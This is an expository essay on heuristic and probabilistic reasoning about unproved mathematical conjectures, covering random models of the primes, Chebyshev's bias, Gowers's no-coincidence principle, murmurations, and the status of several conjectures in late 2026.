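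Pintz also found a failure that this repair cannot fix. If the primes were independent draws, the number of primes up to x would typically differ from its expected value by about √(x/log x). For x = 10^18 that is 155 million. The actual difference is about 22 million. Cramér himself had proved in 1920, assuming the Riemann hypothesis, that the average error is much smaller than his later model implies. (The theorem is one of hundreds that began with "if the Riemann hypothesis is true", which, as Yates (2026) explains in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, the November 2026 proof has confirmed.)

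The primes are more regular than random numbers of the same density. Pintz proves that no model of this kind with independent draws can get the error in the prime count right unless its list of possible primes is almost exactly the list of actual primes. The regularity comes from the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which control that error. Brent (2014), in *Twin primes (seem to be) more random than primes*, reports that the corrected model fits twin primes better than it fits the primes, and uses those zeros to explain why.

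### Chebyshev's bias

Every odd prime leaves remainder 1 or 3 when divided by 4. A random model would split the primes evenly, and in the long run the proportions approach one half each. But in 1853 Pafnuty Chebyshev noticed that primes with remainder 3 usually slightly outnumber those with remainder 1. Up to a million, there are 39,322 with remainder 3 and 39,175 with remainder 1. The remainder-1 primes first take the lead at 26,861 and lose it at the next prime, 26,863.

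The explanation involves an L-function, a relative of the zeta function that tracks the difference between the two kinds of prime. The formula connecting its zeros to the primes counts each prime as 1 and the square of each prime as 1/2. On average, this weighted total splits evenly between the two remainders. The square of an odd number always leaves remainder 1, so the squares make up part of the remainder-1 total, and the primes with remainder 1 fall short by about half the number of primes up to √x. For x = 1,000,000, this gives an expected lead of about 84, and the actual lead was 147.

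In 1994 Michael Rubinstein and Peter Sarnak calculated that the remainder-3 primes lead 99.59 percent of the time on a logarithmic scale, where the stretch from 10^6 to 10^7 counts as much as the stretch from 10^7 to 10^8. Measured in units of √x/log x, the lead equals 1 plus a sum of waves, one for each zero of the L-function above the real axis. The typical size of this sum is about 0.39. The remainder-1 primes lead only when the sum is less than −1, which rarely happens because that is about two and a half times its typical size.

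The calculation rested on two unproved assumptions. Under the generalized Riemann hypothesis, all the relevant zeros lie on one vertical line. Without it, some waves could grow faster than √x and outweigh the constant lead of 1. Under the linear-independence hypothesis, the heights of the zeros above the real axis satisfy no linear equation with whole-number coefficients, except the one whose coefficients are all 0, so we can treat the waves as if their phases were independent. If some heights were related, the waves could line up more often or less often than independent ones, and the figure of 99.59 percent would change.

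The November 2026 proof removes the first assumption. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, describes his own machine checks of the proof and says it covers the Riemann hypothesis and the generalized hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) specifies that this includes every modulus, so the proof covers remainders after division by any number, including 4. The Extended Riemann Hypothesis, which Cook (2026) describes in *Chipping away at the Extended Riemann Hypothesis* as the next target, isn't needed here.

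The linear independence of the zeros' heights remains an assumption, and proving that all the zeros lie on the critical line would not settle it. Linear independence would imply, for example, that no zero is repeated, since two equal heights would be linearly dependent. Even for the zeta function, mathematicians have proved this for only a proportion of the zeros. Lamzouri (2026), in *A New Proof That More Than 2/3 of the Zeros*, shows that at least 67.25 percent of them are not repeated. Chebyshev's bias has a good explanation, much of which is now proved, but the exact percentage is still conditional.

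### Last digits of consecutive primes

Apart from 2 and 5, every prime ends in 1, 3, 7 or 9, and each ending is about equally common. If the last digits of consecutive primes were independent, a prime would share its last digit with the next one about 25 percent of the time. In 2016 Robert Lemke Oliver and Kannan Soundararajan reported that this happens only 18.1 percent of the time among the first hundred million primes. In that range, a prime ending in 9 is followed 7,991,431 times by a prime ending in 1, but only 4,622,916 times by another ending in 9.

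Some of this was to be expected. The next prime can have the same last digit only if the gap is a multiple of 10, and a gap that long passes over a number with each of the other three endings. If every number ending in 1, 3, 7 or 9 were independently prime with the right probability, primes of this size would repeat their last digit about 20 percent of the time. The correction for divisibility by 3, which doubled the number of Goldbach pairs for multiples of 3, also makes a difference of 6 between two primes twice as common as a difference of 2 or 4. This is why a prime ending in 1 is followed slightly more often by one ending in 7 than by one ending in 3, although the number ending in 3 comes first.

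To account for the rest, Lemke Oliver and Soundararajan used the Hardy–Littlewood formula for pairs of primes at every distance. The correction factors for different distances average out to 1 in the long run, but over any finite range they fall slightly short, and the shortfall is concentrated on distances that are multiples of 10. By their estimate, the share of primes near x that repeat their last digit is

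¼ × (1 − (3/2) × log log x / log x),

plus smaller terms. At two billion, around the end of the first hundred million primes, this is 19.6 percent before the smaller terms. The bias disappears in the limit, but so slowly that the same formula gives 24.1 percent for primes with a hundred digits.

The last-digit bias contradicts the naive idea that consecutive primes are independent. The Hardy–Littlewood formula had implied the bias since the 1920s, but no one had worked this out. The derivation is heuristic, because the formula is a conjecture and the derivation makes further simplifying assumptions. It still explains the bias, because it gives a reason to expect it.

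### The presumption of independence

Mathematicians correct random models of the primes by judgement. They first assume that two things are independent, and when someone points out a link, they assume independence apart from that link. Terence Tao described both steps in a 2012 blog post. Schneider (2026) quotes Tao's remark that the models leave number theory "in the curious position of being able to confidently predict the answer" to many problems that number theorists cannot solve.

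Christiano, Neyman and Xu call the starting assumption the presumption of independence. They wrote their paper at the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on AI safety, and they hope to apply the idea to neural networks, for which they expect formal proofs to be impossible. Most of the paper concerns mathematics. They sampled from Wikipedia's 105 pages on unsolved problems in number theory and estimated that they could find a convincing argument of this kind for more than 75 percent of the conjectures. About 30 percent needed only Cramér's model. They warn against taking these figures too seriously, because they themselves judged which arguments were convincing.

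The presumption also gives predictions outside number theory. SHA-256 is a standard function that scrambles data into 256 bits. If its outputs behave like independent random bits, the chance that some 256-bit input gives all zeros is 1 − 1/e, or about 63 percent. Another example is estimating the total weight of all the round trips that visit every point once in a network of weighted one-way links. One estimate uses the links leaving each point, another uses the links arriving at each point, and the two are combined as if they were independent. The combined estimate usually works well, but it does worse than a crude average when a few links are much heavier than the others. Christiano and colleagues traced this to a dependence they had missed. Picking the same heavy link twice violates both the condition that a trip leaves each point once and the condition that it arrives at each point once.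 Correcting for this made the estimates better again.

They want a formal version of this reasoning, as formal logic is for proof. A proof checker takes a statement and a proposed proof, and accepts or rejects it. Their *heuristic estimator* would take a quantity and any collection of arguments about it, and return a best guess, which later arguments could change. They ask for six properties:

- The estimate of a known constant is that constant.
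- The estimate of a sum is the sum of the estimates, and multiplying a quantity by a constant multiplies its estimate by the same constant.
- A proof that a quantity is at least zero has a counterpart among the arguments, after which the estimate is never negative.
- Irrelevant arguments change nothing.
- Repeating or reordering the arguments changes nothing.
- If no argument links X and Y, the estimate of X times Y is the product of their estimates.

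These rule out some natural proposals, such as taking the midpoint between the highest and lowest values that anyone can prove possible. Suppose A and B are each either 0 or 1 and nobody can prove anything else about them. Exactly one of the four combinations must occur, so their probabilities should add up to 1. The midpoint rule gives each combination a probability of 1/2, so they add up to 2.

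They deliberately don't require every new argument to improve the estimate. Suppose A, B and C are each +1 or −1 and we have no idea which. The best guess for their sum is 0. If someone proves that A is +1, the best guess becomes 1. But if B and C both turn out to be −1, the true sum is −1, and a valid argument has made the guess worse. Someone who wants to mislead can choose arguments that do this.

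Christiano and colleagues knew of no estimator with all six properties. Their best attempt tracks selected correlations between quantities and often returns probabilities below 0 or above 1. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), which builds on their paper, found little other work on formalising the rules of such arguments.

They also want the estimator to accept good informal arguments, such as the one for twin primes, and to keep its answer when given misleading ones. But nobody has a definition of a misleading argument. Suppose we let people correct Cramér's model by adding any true fact about the primes and treating them as random apart from that fact. Adding the fact that all primes above 2 are odd improves the model. But Christiano and colleagues note that a rule this permissive would let someone reach any conclusion by choosing facts to suit it. Number theorists accept the correction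 for small divisors and would reject a contrived one, but nobody has written down the rule they are using.

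## Gowers's argument from missing reasons

If the primes behave like the random model, a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture is extremely unlikely. Nobody has proved that they do, yet mathematicians are extremely confident that the conjecture is true. They are just as confident that the digits of π will continue to look random. Gowers wrote his 2023 paper to explain this confidence. He argues that a departure from randomness would need a reason, and that mathematicians have good grounds for thinking no such reason exists.

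### Two premises about π

π is the simplest example because so little is provable about its digits. When Gowers wrote, nobody could even rule out that every digit from some point onwards is a 0 or a 1. Computers had produced 62.8 trillion digits without any sign of a pattern, and the record has since passed 300 trillion. But normality concerns the long run. A number that copied π for a quadrillion digits and then continued with nothing but zeros would pass every test that anyone has run.

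His argument has two premises:

1. If π is not normal, there is a reason for the bias in its digits.
2. Almost any such reason would produce a bias that shows up clearly within the first million digits.

The digits show no bias, so π is very probably normal. One can write the chance that he is wrong as a sum:

P(not normal) = P(not normal, for no reason) + P(not normal, for some reason).

The first premise makes the first term negligible. The second premise, together with the digits, makes the second term small.

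The first premise is the no-coincidence principle applied to π. Gowers admits that he has not rigorously ruled out that π "just happens" to contain only finitely many 7s, but from all his mathematical experience he expects that something so remarkable would have an explanation.

The second premise depends on what could count as a reason for bias. Decimal digits depend on the number 10, which seems to have nothing to do with π. Gowers also knows of no argument that proves a bias for any irrational number built simply from familiar irrational numbers.

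Base 16 is slightly different, because David Bailey, Peter Borwein and Simon Plouffe found a formula that makes the base-16 digits of π very quick to compute, and this link between π and 16 might bias those digits. So far, mathematicians have only used the formula to reduce the question of whether π is normal in base 16 to a simpler-looking question that is also open. The probable answer to that question would make π normal in base 16 too.

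### What the probability is about

The 7 percent chance that 1,006,441 was prime came from the share of similar numbers that are prime. For π, Gowers suggests that the probability is about whether a certain kind of argument exists. One can ask how often reasons of a given kind turn up. If they hardly ever do, a randomly chosen "miracle" that would need such a reason is unlikely to have one, and so is unlikely to happen.

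Gowers tests this on e^(π√163). Someone who has never heard of Heegner numbers will see it as an arbitrary expression, much like π√2 or e^(π²). Asked whether it lies within a million-millionth of a whole number, that person should say almost certainly not, because being that close would need a reason and such reasons are rare. This judgment is sensible even though the answer is wrong.

Further knowledge puts the number in a different class. Learning that 163 is the largest Heegner number shows that 163 is special and makes it more likely that there is a reason, though it doesn't explain anything by itself. Similarly, someone who knows about powers of the golden ratio will see (√2 + 1)^30 as a power of a solution of x² = 2x + 1. The other solution is 1 − √2, or about −0.414, and (√2 + 1)^30 falls short of a whole number by the 30th power of this solution, about 3.3 × 10^(−12).

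The riskiest step in the argument about π is from "nobody has found a reason" to "there is no reason". The no-coincidence principle leads from an observed pattern to a reason. The argument uses it in reverse, from the lack of a reason to the lack of a pattern, but mathematicians have only failed to find a reason. That failure is good evidence only if a reason would have been fairly easy to find. Before 1978, for example, a survey of known arguments would have given no hint of the link between the j-function and the Monster.

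Gowers partly fills this gap with a stronger version of the principle, which says that bigger coincidences are, on average, easier to explain. If π had only finitely many 7s, for example, that would be so extraordinary that we would expect to find out why. Moonshine counts somewhat against this, because one of the most improbable patterns in the subject took fourteen years and a new kind of algebra to explain. Gowers credits a related idea to the number theorist Don Zagier, who argued that many problems in number theory are hard because they ask for a proof that what we expect to happen does happen. If nothing surprising is going on, there may be no explanation to find and no easy proof. On this view, Goldbach's conjecture would be almost certainly true and very hard to prove.

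### Pólya's patterns

Experience with reasons supplies a starting opinion, which evidence then changes. Gowers describes this change using rules that Pólya published in 1954. Under two of these rules, when a conjecture A implies B and B turns out to be true, A becomes very much more credible if B was very improbable in itself, but only a little more credible if B was quite probable anyway.

Both rules follow from Bayes's formula, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence. Because A implies B, the formula simplifies to

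P(A given B) = P(A) / (P(A) + P(B given not A) × P(not A)).

Suppose A has a 10 percent chance of being true. Confirming B raises that to 99 percent if B had only a 0.1 percent chance of being true when A is false, but to only 11 percent if B had a 90 percent chance of being true when A is false.

How impressive a test is therefore depends on what one knows. A beginner may be struck that 10,000,000 is the sum of two primes, since large primes are hard to find. Someone who knows the prime number theorem expects many pairs of primes to have that sum, so this one success gives them almost no new information. A close match between the predicted and actual *number* of pairs is much stronger evidence, because a wrong model would be unlikely to produce one.

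Using the random model to support Goldbach's conjecture raises a puzzle. The claim that the primes behave randomly more or less implies the conjecture, so it cannot be more likely to be true than the conjecture is. But it also implies much more, about twin primes and many other patterns, so it has had many more chances to fail. Someone may therefore have become more confident in the general claim than in Goldbach's conjecture on its own. Once they notice the implication, they should raise their confidence in the conjecture to at least the same level.

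Pólya also had a rule for analogies. If A resembles B, and B turns out to be true, A becomes more credible. His tentative explanation was that both may follow from some more general statement.

Gowers calls this reasoning "pseudo-Bayesian" because mathematicians use phrases like "extremely likely" where Bayes's formula has numbers. The formula also needs a starting probability, which his account of reasons supplies.

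### Miracles without a chance probability

The no-coincidence principle doesn't fit every belief of this kind. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve efficiently, and NP is the class for which it can efficiently check a proposed answer. Nearly all computer scientists believe that the two classes are different. Gowers invites readers to find the two prime factors of 35,873,023, which are 5,347 and 6,709. Multiplying them takes a minute with a pencil, but finding them without a computer takes much longer. If P equalled NP, answers that are easy to check in this way would also be easy to find.

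Gowers finds the idea that P = NP outrageous, since being able to recognise his telephone doesn't make it easy to find. But there is no random model in which P equals NP with some small probability, so "coincidence" is the wrong word. He therefore adds the no-miracle principle, that anything in mathematics that looks like a miracle has a reason behind it. He then argues, as he did for π, that P = NP would be a miracle and so would need a reason, and that there is probably no reason of the required kind.

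Gowers also gives an argument closer to the original principle, which he takes from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of setting variables to true or false to satisfy a list of conditions. Each condition involves three variables and fails for only one of their eight possible settings, so random settings satisfy 7/8 of the conditions on average, and an efficient method can always satisfy at least that many. Johan Håstad proved that if any efficient method were guaranteed to beat 7/8 by a fixed margin, however small, P would equal NP. If P did equal NP, it would be odd that researchers find 87.5 percent easy and 87.6 percent out of reach. Aaronson calls this boundary the "invisible fence". Thousands of problems lie on one side of it or the other, and a single problem on both sides would prove that P = NP.

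The no-miracle principle covers more cases than the no-coincidence principle but is harder to apply. There is no chance probability to multiply by the number of opportunities, so the judgment that something would be a miracle depends on intuition about what is outrageous. Such intuitions have been wrong about algorithms before. For example, a computer can efficiently establish that a large number is not prime without finding any of its factors. Gowers is slightly less sure about P and NP than about π because people keep finding surprising algorithms.

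### Reasons that take effect late

Gowers himself raises the obvious objection to the second premise, which is the number e^(π√163). Its first twelve decimals are all 9s, but the later decimals can't be predicted from them.

He replies that in e^(π√163) a pattern lasts a long time and then stops, whereas for π to fail to be normal, a pattern would have to start after trillions of random-looking digits. He finds it very hard to imagine a proof that this happens.

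Some things in number theory do start late, however. The first positive y for which 1141y² + 1 is a perfect square has 26 digits. Another example involves li(x), a standard estimate of the number of primes up to x. It is too high for every x that anyone has checked, but J. E. Littlewood proved in 1914 that it is too low infinitely often. The lowest known region where this happens is near 1.4 × 10^316. The reason is much like the one behind Chebyshev's bias. Waves from the zeros of the zeta function must line up to overcome a constant lead, and they very rarely do. One can describe this as either a pattern that stops late or a reversal that starts late, so the distinction depends partly on which behaviour one treats as normal.

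*Hard Proofs and Good Reasons* suggests the li(x) case as a possible counterexample to the no-coincidence principle. The exact point of the first reversal is a very unlikely number, and nobody knows why it has that value. This doesn't seem to be a counterexample, because some number had to be the first, and a particular enormous number has no simple description that would make it a miracle in Gowers's sense.

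These examples weaken the second premise a little, but none involves a bias in digits. The closest decimal example is a fraction such as 355/113, whose digits look patternless for 112 places and then repeat. A fraction with denominator q must start repeating within q − 1 places, so a delay of trillions of places needs a denominator in the trillions. π is not a fraction, but the example suggests that a late pattern in its digits would have to come from some very large number connected with π. Simple definitions sometimes produce very large numbers, as in the 1141 example, so this possibility is remote but not absurd.

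The computed digits also provide only limited evidence for normality. In 62.8 trillion random digits, each digit should appear about 6.28 trillion times, give or take 2.4 million. An excess of two parts in a million would stand out, but an excess of one part in a billion would not. A given block of 13 digits should appear about six times, and a given block of 14 digits should probably not appear. Normality covers blocks of every length, so for long blocks the argument relies almost entirely on the claim that there is no reason for some to be more common than others.

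### Coincidences that nobody wrote down

The evidence for the first premise is past experience, which is a biased sample. A match that somebody explains gets into the literature and may get a name, but few other people hear about a match that somebody spent a week on without finding a reason. Mathematicians who recall how often striking matches turned out to have reasons are therefore leaving out many of the failures.

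The bias is probably smaller for the most striking matches, which are the ones the principle is about, because people pass these on before they can explain them. McKay's equation, Ogg's fifteen primes and the M24 match all became well known as puzzles. McKay's equation has since been explained, and Ogg's match has been half explained. The link between M24 and K3 surfaces is still unexplained, and McKay's match with the E8 diagram was unexplained decades later. This is a fairly good record for the principle, but the list is short and all four cases come from one area of mathematics.

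None of the unexplained cases counts strongly against the principle, because mathematicians may still find an explanation. This makes the principle almost impossible to refute, as Zeilberger complained. Evidence can at most show how often, and how soon, mathematicians find explanations.

*Hard Proofs and Good Reasons* raises the problem that the principle may be a "self-fulfilling prophecy". Mathematicians use it to decide what to work on. If a statement could be true only by a coincidence with no reason behind it, they assume it is false and move on, so they rarely discover when such statements are true. Large areas of mathematics could be unexplored as a result.

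Computer searches offer a partial check, because a program doesn't skip formulas that look unpromising. Press's search found matches roughly as good as chance predicts for the number of formulas he tried, allowing for some luck. If reasonless coincidences were much more common than chance predicts, a search like his should have found an excess of matches. But he searched only one small class of formulas, and such a search provides no evidence about statements that cover infinitely many cases.

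### Murmurations

A pattern that researchers found with machine learning in 2022 gives a cleaner test than most, because they published it without an explanation. It concerns elliptic curves, which are equations such as y² = x³ + ax + b with a and b whole numbers. For each prime p, one can count the solutions among the remainders after division by p. This count is typically about p, and the number a_p is p minus the count. A curve's rank measures how plentiful its solutions in fractions are. Rank 0 means that there are only finitely many. Any higher rank means that there are infinitely many, and the higher the rank, the more independent solutions they are built from.

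According to *Murmurations in Short Intervals for Elliptic Curves Ordered by Height* (2026), the discovery grew out of attempts to write programs that predict a curve's rank from a limited list of a_p values. The programs did this surprisingly well. Number theorists could explain part of this success, since they already expected curves of higher rank to have slightly more solutions for a typical prime, and therefore lower values of a_p. Yang-Hui He, Kyu-Hwan Lee, Thomas Oliver and Alexey Pozdnyakov then averaged a_p over large groups of curves with the same rank and similar conductors (the conductor is a whole number that measures a curve's complexity). As p increased, the averages rose and fell in waves, which they called murmurations, after the shifting shapes of flocks of starlings.

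Chance is not a plausible explanation for the waves. For a single curve, a_p is typically about √p in size, so averaging over 5,000 curves for p near 5,000 should leave random noise of about 1. This noise would vary erratically from prime to prime instead of following a smooth wave. The waves also keep their shape when p and the conductors grow in proportion. *Variations on murmurations* (Martin, 2025) lists many related families of objects in which similar patterns have since appeared.

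Explanations came quickly for some of these relatives. Nina Zubrilina proved that murmurations exist for a large family of modular forms, which are functions with symmetries like those of the j-function. Every elliptic curve corresponds to a modular form, but this does not settle the original question, as *Murmurations for elliptic curves ordered by height* (2025) explains. The proofs use trace formulas, which average over a whole family of forms. Only the forms with rational coefficients correspond to elliptic curves, and trace formulas cannot pick these out.

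For the elliptic curves themselves, *Murmurations and ratios conjectures* (Cowan, 2024) derived a version of the pattern, but only by assuming unproved conjectures and sorting curves by height, which depends on the size of a and b, instead of by conductor. Cowan described the original observations as still mysterious, with no theorem or even heuristic prediction to explain them. In November 2026, *Murmurations in Short Intervals for Elliptic Curves Ordered by Height* reported that no formula for the shape of the waves had yet been proved for elliptic curves.

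The no-coincidence principle predicted that there would be a reason for murmurations, and so far this looks right. But number theorists already knew that elliptic curves have a rich structure, so almost any of them would have made the same prediction.

### The seven examples in December 2026

Gowers discusses seven unproved beliefs, and his confidence in them varies. The table gives dates because a list of open problems goes out of date quickly, and AI systems settled several famous ones in 2026.

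| Belief | Confidence in 2023 | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Goldbach's conjecture is true | Extreme | No proof known |
| π is a normal number | Extreme | Open in 2023 |
| The growth rate of Ramsey numbers settles down | High | Open in 2023 |
| Self-avoiding walks of n steps end about n^(3/4) from their start | Extreme | In 2023, proved only under an extra assumption |
| P and NP are different | Almost certain | Open |
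| The Riemann hypothesis is true | At least 90 percent | Proved in November 2026 |
| Factoring large numbers is hard | Fairly high, but well below P and NP | No fast method published |

The Ramsey number R(k, k) is the smallest n such that, whenever every pair among n points is joined by a red or blue line, some k of the points are joined entirely in one colour. It lies between 2^(k/2) and 4^k, so its k-th root lies between √2 and 4. Mathematicians expect this root to approach a fixed value as k grows, although the usual reasons for such behaviour don't seem to apply. Gowers thinks it would be very strange for the root to oscillate forever, and he suggested √2 and 4 as the most natural candidates for the limit. In 2023 Marcelo Campos, Simon Griffiths, Robert Morris and Julian Sahasrabudhe proved an upper bound of the form C^k with C slightly below 4, which rules out 4. This doesn't affect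 Gowers's belief that a limit exists, but guesses about natural values look less reliable than guesses that miracles won't happen.

**Self-avoiding walks.** The n^(3/4) answer relies on physicists' methods and on a plausible assumption about symmetry. Without that assumption, Gowers reports, mathematicians could show only that the average distance is at least n^(1/4) and at most slightly less than n. For a walk of 10,000 steps, the predicted distance is about 1,000, while the proved range runs from about 10 to nearly 10,000. Confidence in the n^(3/4) answer depends on a general belief that the physicists' methods work for some reason nobody fully understands. Those methods have occasionally led to claims that mathematicians later disproved.

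**The Riemann hypothesis.** This is the only one of the seven with a clear verdict. The hypothesis says that all the relevant zeros of the zeta function lie on a single line. In 2023 the evidence included a computer check of every zero up to a height of 3 × 10^12 and a proof that at least 40 percent of the zeros lie on the line. Gowers found it hard to imagine a natural set with most, but not all, of its points on a line. The number theorist Peter Sarnak gave another argument, that the hypothesis has many surprising consequences and mathematicians had proved a good number of them by other means. This argument fits Pólya's first pattern.

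The main doubt came from Andrew Odlyzko, who had computed huge numbers of zeros and was agnostic about the Riemann hypothesis. He pointed out that the zeta function approaches its long-run behaviour very slowly, so a counterexample could lie far beyond anything a computer had reached. Gowers stopped short of certainty because of this worry that a reason might take effect only very far out, which e^(π√163) also raises for π.

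Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with the company's AI model Claude, released a computer-checked proof on 20 November 2026, and Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that several groups compiled it independently that day. Gowers's 90 percent estimate favored the correct outcome, but one result is weak evidence about whether such estimates are accurate. He gave that outcome only 1.8 times as much probability as an agnostic who said 50 percent. Showing that mathematicians are right to be so confident would require many settled conjectures with estimates recorded in advance.

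In late 2026 there were rumours of a proof that P equals NP. As of 28 November, America 2.0's *Has RSA encryption been broken?* (2026), which tracks such claims, listed none with a published proof.

**Factoring.** Gowers was most cautious about this example, for good reasons. A fast factoring method wouldn't make P equal NP, as far as anyone knows, so the fence argument gives little support to the belief that factoring is hard. Peter Shor showed that a quantum computer could factor quickly. László Babai found an unexpectedly fast method for a problem about comparing networks. Like factoring, that problem is in NP but is probably not among its hardest. Babai's result therefore makes a fast factoring method a little more credible, by Pólya's rule about analogies.

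At one point Gowers says that factoring is believed to take more than "subexponential" time. This must be a slip, since the best existing method, the number field sieve, is already subexponential, as his later description of it implies. The open question is whether there is a polynomial-time method, one whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of digits.

No such method was public in early December 2026. An Anthropic engineer used Claude to help factor a 270-digit number in September, but Newsroom America's *Rumors of AI Factoring Breakthrough Stir Encryption Fears* (2026) notes that this required better coordination of computers, not a new algorithm. According to BigGo Finance's *Rumors Swirl That AI Has Cracked RSA* (2026), AI-generated papers from Google Research proved the running time of the number field sieve without the unproved assumptions that earlier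 estimates needed. The papers confirmed the old estimate but did not make the method faster.

The situation could still change. On 2 December, US security agencies said that AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries affecting some encryption now in use. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that the accompanying guidance contains no statement that any of the algorithms it lists have been broken. Tangermann (2026), in *NSA Says AI Labs Have Broken Major Encryption Protocols*, adds that no AI company had announced a way to break RSA, the widely used system that depends on factoring being hard.

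### A principle without a justification

Counting descriptions partly justifies the no-coincidence principle. Every description of a pattern can be written as a string of bits so that no description is the beginning of another. Kraft's inequality then implies that the sum of 2^(−L) over all descriptions, where L is the length of the description in bits, is at most 1. A pattern counts as outrageous if its chance probability is below 2^(−L−20), about a million times smaller than 2^(−L). If facts without reasons turned out as chance predicts, the expected number of outrageous coincidences in all of mathematics would be less than one millionth.

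The calculation assumes that facts without reasons behave like random draws. This assumption is very close to what the principle claims, so the calculation mostly replaces one unexplained claim with another. It also leaves out mathematicians' observation that so many patterns do have reasons.

At the end of the paper, Gowers says that he gave no justification for the no-miracle principle because he finds it "rather mysterious". He asks why mathematics should be so full of patterns whose explanations sometimes open up whole new areas of study. Adapting a phrase of the physicist Eugene Wigner, he calls this "the unreasonable coherence of mathematics", and says that it seems miraculous and needs an explanation of its own.

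## Natural and artificial statements

Gowers defines a miracle as an outcome that was very unlikely beforehand and has a very simple description. Every outcome has some description, so the definition depends on telling simple descriptions from contrived ones. The same problem comes up when someone tries to predict how a pattern continues from its first few cases, because infinitely many rules fit any finite list of cases.

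### Three patterns that break

If straight lines join every pair of points chosen on a circle, and no three lines cross at the same spot inside, the lines divide the disc into 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 regions for 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 points, but into 31 regions for six points.

Gowers thinks 32 is clearly the most natural guess for someone who has seen only 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, since each number is double the one before. His invented rule of "troubling", doubling a number if it is at most 10 and trebling it otherwise, also fits, but gives 48 after 16. A quartic (a polynomial of degree 4) fits too, but some polynomial of degree 4 or less fits any five numbers, so the fit is no evidence for the quartic.

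A little thought about the circle makes the quartic the best guess. Every region has a corner at one of the n points or at a crossing of two lines. Each of the n points touches n regions and each crossing touches four. Every choice of four points produces one crossing, so there are n(n−1)(n−2)(n−3)/24 crossings, and the number of regions is at most

n² + n(n−1)(n−2)(n−3)/6,

which is never more than n⁴. For 13 points this bound is 3,029, while doubling would give 4,096, so doubling has to fail by then. The simplest formulas that grow no faster than n⁴ are polynomials of degree 4 or less. Only one of these gives 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, and its next value is 31.

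Gowers uses Bayes's formula to work out how much the sixth point should convince us. He gives a probability of 3/4 that a nice formula exists, in which case it is almost certainly this quartic. If there is none, he gives a 1/6 chance that the answer is 31 anyway. After someone counts 31 regions, the probability of the nice formula is

(3/4) / (3/4 + 1/6 × 1/4) = 18/19.

Seven points give 57 regions, which is the quartic's next value, and the probability rises to about 199/200.

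The quartic is correct. If we draw the lines one at a time, each new line adds one region, plus one more for every line it crosses. The total is therefore 1 plus the number of lines plus the number of crossings. This equals the sum of the first five entries in the row of Pascal's triangle that starts 1, n−1. Each full row adds up to a power of 2, and for up to five points the first five entries include the whole row, so the total is a power of 2. The row for six points is 1, 5, 10, 10, 5, 1, and leaving out the final 1 gives 31 instead of 32. For ten points the row is symmetrical and has ten entries, so the first five add up to half of 512, which is 256, another power of 2.

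The second pattern comes from integrals that David and Jonathan Borwein published in 2001. The area under the curve (sin x)/x from zero to infinity is π/2. Multiplying the curve by sin(x/3)/(x/3) leaves the area at exactly π/2, and so does then multiplying by the corresponding factors for 5, 7, 9, 11 and 13. Including the factor for 15 as well reduces the area by about 2.3 × 10^(−11).

A random walk explains both the pattern and where it stops. A walker starts at 0 and moves a random distance of up to 1/3 in either direction, then up to 1/5, and so on, with one step for each extra factor. The area is π/2 times the probability that the walker ends within a distance of 1 from the start. With steps through 1/13, the walker can get at most 0.955 from the start, so this probability is exactly 1. Adding the 1/15 step raises the maximum to 1.022, and the walker ends more than 1 from the start about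 one time in 68 billion. Multiplying every curve by 2 cos x raises the distance limit from 1 to 2, so the area stays at π/2 until the factor for 113. That factor lowers the area by about 2.3 × 10^(−138), too little for an ordinary numerical check to detect.

The third pattern concerns li(x), the estimate of the number of primes from the previous section. Its full name is the logarithmic integral, and it adds up Gauss's density 1/log t for t up to x. Granville and Martin, in *Prime Number Races*, compare it with the true count:

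| x | li(x) minus the number of primes | The same after subtracting ½ li(√x) |
|---|---|---|
| 10^8 | 753 | 131 |
| 10^12 | 38,262 | −1,050 |
| 10^16 | 3,214,631 | 333,527 |
| 10^22 | 1,932,355,207 | −126,677,992 |

Littlewood's theorem guarantees exceptions to the pattern suggested by the middle column, that li(x) is always too high. No specific exception is known, and calculations by Jan Büthe, cited by Lichtman, Martin and Pomerance (2018) in *Primes in prime number races*, confirm that there are none between 2 and 10^19. In 1933 Stanley Skewes showed, assuming the Riemann hypothesis, that the first exception is below 10^(10^(10^34)). Later work has lowered this bound to about 1.4 × 10^316, the figure given earlier.

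As with Chebyshev's bias, the squares of the primes make li(x) too high, by about half the number of primes up to √x. The last column of the table removes this excess, and what remains is sometimes positive and sometimes negative. Rubinstein and Sarnak calculated that exceptions make up about 0.000026 percent of all numbers on a logarithmic scale. Like their percentage for Chebyshev's bias, this figure still depends on the linear-independence hypothesis. With exceptions this rare, a search up to 10^19 would almost certainly find none, so finding none is very weak evidence that li(x) is *always* too high.

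### Goodman's riddle

The philosopher Nelson Goodman showed that the problem of choosing a rule also arises outside mathematics. He defined "grue", which in Gowers's version means green up to some date, such as the start of 2050, and blue afterwards. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. We conclude that emeralds will still be green in 2051, but it is hard to say why the same observations don't support the conclusion that they will be blue.

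Gowers constructs a similar variant of Goldbach's conjecture, in which every even number above 2 is a sum of two primes except the powers of 2^1,000,000,000. Both conjectures hold for every even number checked so far, up to 4 × 10^18. The variant's first exception has about 301 million digits, whereas the largest prime known when he wrote had about 25 million.

He rejects the variant because it could be false without a miracle. Goldbach's conjecture is false only if the primes do something extraordinary at some large even number, whereas the variant is false if they just keep behaving as they always have. The random model predicts that 2^1,000,000,000 is a sum of two primes in more than 10^(300 million) ways.

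The close match between the predicted and actual *number* of pairs separates the two conjectures, because it supports the random model, which makes Goldbach's conjecture nearly certain and the variant nearly impossible. The individual checks don't favor either one. Both conjectures imply that every number up to 4 × 10^18 will pass, so by Bayes's formula the checks raise the probability of both by the same factor.

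Goodman could reply with a variant of the random model that holds for every even number except the powers of 2^1,000,000,000. All the counts so far fit this variant too. To reject it, we have to say that a model with no built-in exceptions is simpler, and therefore likelier, than one with exceptions where nobody has looked. Gowers admits that his account of miracles is not "Goodman-proof".

A partial defence is that, for every even number beyond the checked range, we could conjecture that it is the only exception to Goldbach's conjecture. At most one of these conjectures can be true, so their probabilities add up to at most 1, and all but a few must be tiny. However, this doesn't settle which few deserve a higher probability, and someone could still insist that the conjecture about 2^1,000,000,000 is one of them.

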